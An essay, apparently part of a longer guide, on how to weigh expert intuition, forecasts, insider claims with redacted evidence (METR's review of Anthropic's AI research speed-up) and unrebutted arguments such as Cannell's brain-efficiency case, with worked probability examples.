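Experts also rely on intuition. A researcher may feel sure that a method won't scale but be unable to explain why. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when such feelings deserve trust. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement and Klein much of his studying people whose intuitions worked, so they expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

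Klein had interviewed fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse. Other researchers had found nurses who recognised life-threatening infections in newborn babies before blood tests showed them. The nurses couldn't at first explain how, but in detailed interviews they described specific signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition becomes reliable when the environment contains cues that reliably indicate what will happen, and when people have enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Diagnosing infections in newborns meets both conditions. Predicting the price of a single share meets neither very well, because traders would already have acted on any public information that could predict it.

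An expert's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. People feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is thin or repetitive. Many professionals are also skilled at only part of their work, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. For example, auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud.

A claim of a bottleneck mixes judgements that meet these conditions with judgements that don't:

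| Judgement | Regular cues? | Quick feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| What current models fail at | Yes | Yes, tests take hours or days |
| Whether a known fix will help a small model | Mostly | Yes, within days or weeks |
| Whether the fix will still work in the largest models | Partly | Slow, and each test is expensive |
| How long a new power station or chip factory will take | Mostly | Slow, but there are many past cases |
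| Whether anyone will find a workaround within five years | Few | No |
| Whether the shortage will slow AI overall | Few | No |

An engineer who trains large models deserves a lot of trust about what fails today, but less about when someone will solve it. A researcher with a 30-year career can make only six five-year forecasts that don't overlap, and the field may have changed completely between the first and the last. The lithography experts, for example, knew the lenses and chemicals of their day very well, but that knowledge didn't let them predict how much Nikon and Canon would improve the lenses.

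Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Similarly, a research director who thinks a method is hopeless can decline to fund it, then take its lack of results as confirmation.

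The philosopher Mizrahi goes further, arguing in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have nearly the same biases. As a general rule, this is hard to reconcile with the nurses, or with the livestock judges, test pilots and mathematicians whom Kahneman and Klein list among the professions with real expertise. It seems much more accurate for long-range forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events for about fifteen years, and their long-term forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that history is too complex for anyone to predict that far ahead.

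AI progress may be easier to forecast than politics, since compute and benchmark scores have followed fairly steady trends. But extending those trends doesn't require an understanding of neural networks. Experts are more useful for explaining why a trend might change, though they get the least feedback on those explanations.

### What experts predict and how well they do

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics. People often cite it as evidence that AI progress will soon stall.

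The answers support the narrower claim that general intelligence depends on something besides scale. A respondent could doubt that scaling alone will be enough and still expect somebody to find the missing method within three years, since the question didn't cover when a workaround would arrive. It also didn't cover whether progress would slow. AI could improve very fast for a decade under the current approach and still fall short of general intelligence.

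That 76% of respondents doubted scaling doesn't mean there is a 76% chance it will fail. If the doubters gave scaling a 20% chance of success on average and everyone else gave it 70%, the group's average would be 32%. The question was also about "current approaches," which in early 2025 had only recently come to include models that reason at length. Developers have changed their methods since, so later progress doesn't show that the majority was wrong.

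Forecasts with dates are easier to judge. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record. One question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that it would happen by 2025 and the superforecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025.

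A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible:

| Forecast | Probability given | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Someone who says 50% to everything | 50% | 0.25 |

The experts did slightly better, but both groups did much worse than a coin toss would have. One surprising result is not enough to conclude that either group forecasts badly, since events with an 8.6% chance sometimes happen. Across all the questions resolved by 2025, many about other subjects, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Expertise in AI seems to have helped a little with AI questions, but not enough to prevent a large mistake.

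Experts also sometimes expect AI to advance sooner than it does. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was too early, as were many forecasts about self-driving cars. Experts and superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do in a contest with clear rules and checkable answers, while the optimists overestimated how soon it would replace people in messy jobs. A reader who wants to adjust an expert's forecast should look for past forecasts of the same kind rather than assume that AI will always arrive earlier than experts expect.

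People who study AI progress for a living are sometimes surprised by it too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team didn't expect to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and thought that anyone who changed their mind a lot because of the report had made a mistake earlier. But it is easier to learn from forecasters who wrote down a number beforehand than from people who recall afterwards that they expected it.

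### Who benefits from the claim?

AI companies raise money by persuading investors that progress will continue. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's figures were unaudited and appeared days after the company had filed to go public. However, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold rise in lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A company's claim deserves more trust when it weakens the company's case to investors, as this one does.

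Companies can also have reasons to play down their progress. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, so a high estimate of that acceleration could bring new obligations and unwelcome attention from governments.

Sceptics have interests as well. LeCun has co-founded a company that works on alternatives to language models, and Marcus has argued for hybrid systems for decades. A scientist at a university with few chips has reason to hope that clever ideas will matter more than scale. People who warn about the dangers of AI also have an interest, since they get more attention if progress looks fast. These interests don't make anyone's claims false, and most of these people probably chose their work because they already believed what they now argue.

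A reader can allow for a person's stake in a claim by asking how likely they would be to make it if it were false. Suppose the head of a lab would deny a bottleneck 95% of the time if there were none, and 80% of the time if there were one. If the reader starts at even odds, a denial raises the chance that there is no bottleneck from 50% to only 54%, but an admission raises the chance that there is one from 50% to 80%. The same reasoning applies to a well-known sceptic who admits that a problem is nearly solved.

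A proposer's interests matter only for the parts of an argument that a reader can't check. For example, readers need to know who funded the work if the proposer chose which experiments to publish, but not if the work is a calculation they have just repeated.

### What insiders know

Sometimes the people with the strongest interests also have the best evidence. OpenAI's pretraining losses were private until November 2026, so outsiders couldn't see how little they had fallen in 2024 and 2025. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, and can run them with far more compute than customers can afford. An outsider who claims that models have stopped improving may therefore be judging from older models.

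Access doesn't guarantee understanding, though. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much of the company's speed-up came from AI. Employees are also not very good at measuring their own productivity. METR (2026) reviewed a report that Anthropic wrote in February and found that a survey of staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Redwood Research also doubted an earlier suggestion that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive.

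An insider's statement is most useful when it reports something specific that outsiders can't see, such as a loss curve or a failed training run. A claim like "We see no wall" is much less useful, because it combines private evidence with a long-range forecast, and the speaker may be no better at forecasting than anyone else.

#### Evidence that readers can't see

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, is an unusually clear example of an argument that outsiders cannot fully check. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on what was missing. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

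Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions hide most of METR's argument. Readers can see what METR concluded, but they can't fully judge the argument for themselves, so they have to rely partly on METR's authority. They can still apply Goldman's tests for deciding whether to trust an expert.

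In the published part of its argument, METR gives a wide range of estimates and identifies the assumptions that matter, which suggests that it isn't hiding the weak points. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. METR also depends on AI companies for access, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. But METR concluded in its review of the February report that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case, which is evidence that it isn't too friendly. METR's team also hadn't expected a large acceleration, so it was probably not just confirming its own view.

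Agreement from others is weaker evidence than it seems. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he works for the company and had seen much of the same evidence. The METR team was not unanimous. METR notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw all of it might still be unsure.

An earlier public summary may have been true, but it left out how close Anthropic's estimate was to a twofold speed-up and how uncertain the company was. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private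 report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can't safely guess whether the hidden evidence favors acceleration. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case for acceleration than it was allowed to publish. He could be right, since a company would want to keep a successful new method from its rivals. But a company would also have reason to hide that a popular method had stopped working, because rivals who knew this could avoid wasting chips on it.

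METR's statement that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months is some evidence, but weaker than a published analysis would be. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% chance that a significant bottleneck will slow Anthropic within the year. Suppose also that METR would report seeing no evidence of one 90% of the time if none were coming, and half the time if one were, because some obstacles appear only when a lab reaches them. The reader should then lower their estimate from 50% to 36%. A reader who thinks METR would nearly always spot a coming bottleneck should lower it much further.

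Giving other people the same access could reduce this dependence on one team's judgement. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the full report. A second technical team would help more with assessing bottlenecks, especially if its members wrote down their conclusions about the hidden evidence before learning METR's.

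## What should you believe when nobody has answered the argument?

Readers of METR's assessment knew that a competent team had examined the evidence, but many technical arguments about AI never get that much scrutiny. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a very long post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argued that the human brain is close to what physics allows for a computer of its kind. If so, an AI that matches the brain will have used up most of the possible hardware improvements and can't quickly surpass it by much. More than a year later, hardly anyone had checked the argument in detail.

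### The energy argument

If practical computers could become a million times as energy-efficient as the brain, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after AI caught up with people, and AI that speeds up research might compress that progress into a much shorter time. In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky put the gap at about a millionfold. Cannell thought it was far smaller, which would leave little room for a sudden leap.

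His calculation starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A bit has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states can't shrink, so the surroundings must gain states, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 0.02 electronvolts (one electronvolt, or eV, is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules).

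Cannell argued that a useful computer needs much more than this, because random thermal motion easily flips a bit that has so little energy behind it:

| Energy per bit | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| 0.02 eV | 49% |
| 0.1 eV | 1% |
| 1 eV | about 10⁻²⁵ |

Cannell then applied these figures to wires, which account for much of the energy use in both brains and chips. He treated a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that pass a bit along using up to 1 eV per tile. A millimetre contains a million such tiles, so at 1 eV each, sending a bit that far uses a million eV, or about 160 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Cannell rounded this to 100 femtojoules, and allowed for about 10 if the signals are weaker and the system corrects errors. Real chips use between 10 and 100 femtojoules, which he took as good support for the model.

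On this model, the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, need about the same amount. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so it would be within about a factor of ten of the minimum power it needs. Cannell estimated that the graphics processors of 2021 were within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limit.

### Why hardly anyone replied

In his April 2023 post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered money to anyone who would examine Cannell's technical claims. He wrote that the analysis had impressed him, but that he couldn't judge whether it was correct and was puzzled by the lack of discussion.

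Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in physics, gave one explanation in the comments. Parts of the energy discussion seemed wrong to him, but he hadn't wanted to spend time on it because "it seems not to be a crux for anything". A crux is a point that would change the conclusion if it were settled the other way. Byrnes pointed out that an AI as capable as a person could use 1,000 times as much power as a brain and still cost less to run than a minimum-wage worker. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the AI would use about 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

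Cannell largely agreed, but replied that energy matters a great deal for robots and that all the world's electricity would power only 250 million such systems. Yet 250 million human-level AI workers would hardly mean progress had stalled, and Cannell himself predicted in his post that there would be billions of brain-scale AI agents without a dramatic increase in the world's power use. His physics could be correct and still not establish a bottleneck, because the first premise, that progress depends on beating the brain's energy efficiency, would be false. Cannell was disputing a narrower claim, that an AI could become vastly more capable within hours or days on the hardware it already has.

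Byrnes's second reason for saying little was that he thought explaining his disagreement with Cannell about how the brain learns could reveal dangerous information. To an outsider, that kind of silence looks the same as having no objection.

Others replied and then gave up. One critic said he would probably stop responding to Cannell because they were talking past each other and he found Cannell's tone tiresome. When critics leave for reasons like these, the author's reply comes last, and a reader who sees only the end of the thread may think the objections failed.

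### What the prize turned up

Gietelink Oldenziel said he would reward entries that engaged seriously with the technical claims and advanced the debate, without judging who was right. General arguments about how fast AI will take off didn't count. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the contest drew more than 100 technically informed comments, and in July 2023 four people won $150 each. Cannell paid part of the prize money.

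One winner, who writes as DaemonicSigil, had already argued in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that erasing a bit requires energy but moving one has no minimum energy requirement. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A reliable bit doesn't have to waste 1 eV either, since a computer can in principle recover most of the energy it used to store the bit. DaemonicSigil later did the mathematics and concluded that reliable erasure can use about as little energy as Landauer's limit, some 50 times less than Cannell had assumed.

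Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which throw that energy away, and that computers which recover it may never be practical. He conceded that he should state this qualification more consistently. The qualification matters a lot because future inventors could avoid a limit on conventional computers by using a different design, which they couldn't do if the limit were set by thermodynamics.

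Byrnes, another winner, disputed the limit even for ordinary wires. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, he explains that chips waste energy because they use the same voltage to switch transistors and to send signals down wires. A normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal in a wire would be readable at about 0.7 millivolts. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so a signal at 500 millivolts loses roughly half a million times as much energy as necessary.

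Byrnes calls the close match between Cannell's model and real chips a coincidence. The textbook formula for charging a wire to 500 millivolts also gives a loss of around 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, without assuming any tiles. Since both predict the same loss, the match can't favour Cannell's model. Only the textbook formula implies that the loss would fall if engineers lowered the voltage.

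The simplest counterexample came from a winner called spxtr, who used the published specifications of a coaxial cable:

1. Put 1 watt of signal into 100 metres of cable at 5 gigahertz. About 0.09 watts comes out, and the cable turns the other 0.91 into heat.
2. By Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the cable can carry about 160 billion bits a second.
3. Dividing the heat by the number of bits and the length gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

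That is nearly 200 times below Cannell's lower figure of 10 femtojoules. The example shows that 10 femtojoules isn't a physical minimum for metal wires, but it doesn't show how to build a better chip, because such a cable is far too thick to fit inside one.

Yudkowsky couldn't see how a synapse could be near any limit on energy efficiency, since each signal across it releases around 10,000 molecules that the cell then has to pump back. Cannell replied that, besides passing on a bit, a synapse stores a connection strength and multiplies the signal by it, which takes many charged particles if the multiplication is to be precise. DaemonicSigil had objected that nothing in physics requires doing this multiplication the brain's way. By Cannell's method, it takes about 6,000 eV, against a theoretical minimum of 0.32 eV for a digital version. Cannell thought the lower figure meaningless because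 it leaves out the circuits and wires that a real multiplier needs.

Another commenter found that Cannell had estimated temperatures as if brains and chips cooled only by radiating heat, although blood also cools brains and heat sinks help cool chips. Cannell said he had meant the estimate only as a starting point, and that correcting it probably wouldn't change his conclusion much.

Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas. By the end of the contest he had become "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He called his judgement a layman's, so the awards don't settle the physics. The cable calculation is better evidence because anyone can repeat it. Cannell's practical forecast, that conventional chips had less than a tenfold gain in energy efficiency left, held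 up better than his theory. Byrnes himself did not expect low-voltage wiring to reach commercial chips soon.

### When silence is evidence

In early 2023, someone might have reasoned that Cannell's argument was probably sound because nobody had refuted it. The strength of that reasoning depends on how likely it is that someone would have refuted the argument if it were flawed.

Suppose a reader gives an argument a 40% chance of being sound, and suppose that sound arguments never get a convincing rebuttal. Let d be the probability that someone would have exposed a fatal flaw by now if there were one. If no rebuttal has appeared, the chance that the argument is sound is

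0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − d))

| Chance that a flaw would have come to light (d) | Credence after no rebuttal |
|---|---|
| 0%, because nobody looked | 40% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 87% |

The likelihood ratio, 1/(1 − d), is the probability of the silence if the argument is sound divided by its probability if the argument is flawed. It is 1 in the first row, 2 in the second and 10 in the third.

Four things largely determine d:

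| Condition | What to ask | Cannell's argument before the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Has anyone read it who could find the flaw? | Some had, but few people know chips, thermodynamics and neuroscience |
| Motive | Would they care enough to check it? | Byrnes thought nothing important depended on it |
| Time | Could they finish the job? | It took long threads and several separate posts |
| Access to data | Can they see what the author saw? | Yes, the sources were public |

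Suppose the chances are 80% for a competent reader, 25% for enough motive, 50% for enough time and 100% for access. Multiplying them gives a d of 10%, so a year without a rebuttal raises the reader's credence only from 40% to 43%. If a prize raised motive and time to 80% each, d would be 51%, and continued silence would raise credence to about 58%. Three months of silence with a prize on offer can therefore be stronger evidence than a year without one. For claims about AI companies, critics often lack access. Outsiders can't refute evidence Anthropic has redacted, so their failure to do so is almost no reason to believe the claim.

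Silence can even count against an argument, because experts often ignore a post that looks wrong at a glance, whereas people tend to cite and build on a good one. If 80% of flawed arguments get no response of any kind, but only 50% of sound ones do, then a reader who thought an argument had a 40% chance of being sound should lower that to 29% when nobody responds.

### Failed searches for a workaround

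The third premise of a bottleneck claim, that no workaround will arrive, also tends to rest on the absence of a known workaround after people have looked for one.

*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) defends treating a failed search for rival theories as evidence for the existing one. It focuses on theories that experiments can't yet test, such as string theory. Physicists who have looked hard for a rival theory and found none often become more confident in the one they have. If there are few possible rivals, a search for them is more likely to fail, and the existing theory is also more likely to be right. A failed search therefore raises the probability of the theory. The proof's main assumptions are that the number of rivals is the only connection between the search's outcome and the theory's success, and that this number is independent of how hard the problem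 is. The result holds for anyone who isn't already certain that there are infinitely many rivals.

van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof can't persuade anyone who denies that theories can gain support without experiments. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, addresses the size of the effect, and argues that a successful field can plausibly meet the conditions for a large one.

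Dawid and colleagues themselves point out the main weakness, which is that a search can also fail because the problem is too hard for the people searching. To illustrate with workarounds, suppose there is a 50% chance that a workaround exists and, if it does, a 50% chance that it is easy to find. A search finds an easy workaround 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. If the search fails, the chance that no workaround exists rises from 50% to 67%. But if you had thought from the start that any workaround was 90% likely to be hard to find, it would rise to only 55%.

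A bottleneck can still slow progress, though, if a workaround exists but nobody can find it in time. In the first example, the first search has a 75% chance of failing. If it fails, a second search of the same kind has a 94% chance of failing too. So a failed search can be strong evidence that nobody will find a workaround in the next few years, even if it is weak evidence that none exists.

This reasoning only works if future searchers are no better than past ones. Mathematicians failed for decades to multiply integers in fewer than about n log n steps, and then an AI system did it. If better searchers could find hard workarounds 60% of the time, the 94% figure would drop to 79%.

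The philosopher Kyle Stanford is much more suspicious of failed searches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out his "New Induction" from the history of science. Physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. Each time, the evidence they already had also supported the later theory, but nobody had thought of it yet. If this has happened repeatedly, scientists today are probably missing good alternatives too. The article also cites the physicist Pierre Duhem, who had earlier asked why light must be either a stream of particles or a wave. The later quantum theory of light doesn't fit either picture.

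DaemonicSigil made much the same point about chips. Cannell had dismissed light and superconductors, the two known ways of moving bits with almost no energy loss, as impractical, but that doesn't rule out a way nobody has invented.

Many philosophers think this kind of worry is too easy to raise, since one can always say that an unknown alternative might exist. Philip Kitcher replies "give us a rival explanation", and he will consider whether it threatens the accepted one only once he has it. Byrnes could meet a similar demand in the case of wires. He listed tiny voltage converters next to each transistor, mechanical switches and transistors based on quantum tunnelling, some of which exist as laboratory prototypes.

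Much of the conflict between the two views disappears once a claim specifies a date. Einstein's mechanics came more than 200 years after Newton's, so Stanford's history gives good reason to doubt that an obstacle is permanent but little reason to expect a workaround by 2029. The most useful record for judging a dated claim is how often comparable searches in the same field succeeded within a similar number of years. Dawid and colleagues similarly suggest using the fate of related theories to estimate how many alternatives a new theory has.

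### Arguments that always sound right

Some readers can't tell a good technical argument from a bad one, and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks they should admit it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. The book convinced him completely, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other eccentric historians, whose theories all seemed proven but contradicted one another. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

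Alexander's reasoning is correct as a matter of probability. If a reader finds 80% of both sound and unsound arguments convincing, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is sound, and a reader who gave it a 40% chance of being sound should stay at 40%. If the reader finds only 60% of unsound arguments convincing, being convinced should raise that 40% to 47%.

His experience also suggests a way for readers to test their own judgment about AI. They could read the best case for a software intelligence explosion and the best case that limited compute will prevent one. If each seems unanswerable until they read the other, how convinced they feel isn't a reliable guide on this subject.

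One objection is that people can use this attitude as an excuse to ignore good arguments, especially unwelcome ones. Alexander partly accepts this. He grants that people without this helplessness are more likely to fall for nonsense, but thinks only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. If every reader dismissed new arguments and kept their old opinions, nobody would check anything, d would be zero, and the survival of an argument would be no evidence that it was right.

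A reader can avoid this by deciding separately what to believe and what to investigate. Gietelink Oldenziel couldn't evaluate Cannell's physics, so he paid other people to examine it rather than accepting or dismissing it. That is worth doing when being wrong would have serious consequences, even if the argument has only a 10% chance of being sound.

### AI systems as checkers

As of late 2026, AI systems can do part of the checking. They have overturned technical beliefs that experts had left unrefuted for decades, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If such systems try hard to refute an argument and fail, that is stronger evidence for the argument than the fact that people haven't answered it.

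But AI systems also make mistakes when they criticise arguments. Claude Opus largely wrote a reply to Apple's puzzle paper, and the reply's main calculation was wrong. And no proof checker could have settled whether a wire behaves like a row of one-nanometre tiles, because that question is about how the mathematics applies to real wires.

An AI reviewer's verdict is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how often it reports flaws in both sound and flawed arguments. Suppose a model reports a serious flaw in 90% of flawed arguments but also in 60% of sound ones. If a reader starts with 40% credence that an argument is sound, an objection from the model should lower that to only 31%, and no objection should raise it to 73%. Readers can estimate these rates by giving the model arguments they already understand, some with a planted error, such as a Landauer limit ten times too high. They can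 then check for themselves any objection it raises, as they would a person's.

### Late answers to arguments for fast progress

Optimists about the pace of AI make unanswered arguments too. Yudkowsky's claim of a millionfold gap between the brain and the physical limits supported the idea that AI could improve very suddenly. Cannell did not attack that claim directly until the 2023 post *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. In 2022, someone who treated the lack of a direct rebuttal as proof would have had to accept two contradictory figures, Yudkowsky's and Cannell's much smaller one.

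More recently, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. After the estimate became public, Tadepalli argued that METR had overlooked the growth of research compute. Anyone who took the lack of that objection in the first days as confirmation of the estimate would have been too hasty. The same four conditions apply here. Enthusiasts have little motive to look for flaws in a forecast they like, and outsiders lack the companies' data.

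A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post defended the fast view by arguing that it needs only one open route, so if better software can't produce a sudden leap, better hardware might. That is fair, and it mirrors the point that any one of several obstacles could cause a slowdown. But anyone relying on a particular route still has to show that each of its steps would work, just as anyone predicting a bottleneck has to support all four premises.

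### What to do with an unanswered argument

To find out whether an unanswered argument matters to a forecast, it helps to assume that the argument is completely right and ask what would follow. If AI that uses 1,000 times as much power as a brain is still cheaper than a person, a forecast of what AI can do may not depend on the physics of wires.

**You can check one step that the conclusion requires.** It should be a step that a known fact or a short calculation could refute. In the cable example, three lines of arithmetic tested Cannell's claim about wires without requiring an opinion on neuroscience.

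**One test is whether the argument would have ruled out past progress.** It can be applied by putting in the figures from five years ago. LeCun's formula for accumulating errors fails if it assumes that mistakes are never repaired, because it then rules out long programs and proofs that AI systems have since produced. Cannell's argument does better, because he placed the chips of 2021 well short of their limit. Passing this test doesn't make an argument right, but failing it means that at least one assumption is wrong.

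**You can ask for criticism, and pay for it if necessary.** The awards for checking *Brain Efficiency* came to $600. It helps to establish exactly what is being claimed first. Cannell's first list of central claims didn't mention the brain, and he added two more after a commenter complained that his position kept shifting. A prize should also reward people who confirm a doubtful step, or it will attract only those who expect to find a flaw. A verdict from a judge who knows the subject would be more informative than a layman's.

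A reader who thinks a claim about 2029 is 40% likely to be true could write down that number, the names of the people who have agreed to check the argument for it, and a date to look again, such as June 2027. If those people have tried hard by then and found no flaw, the number should go up. If none of them has checked the argument, the number should stay at 40%.
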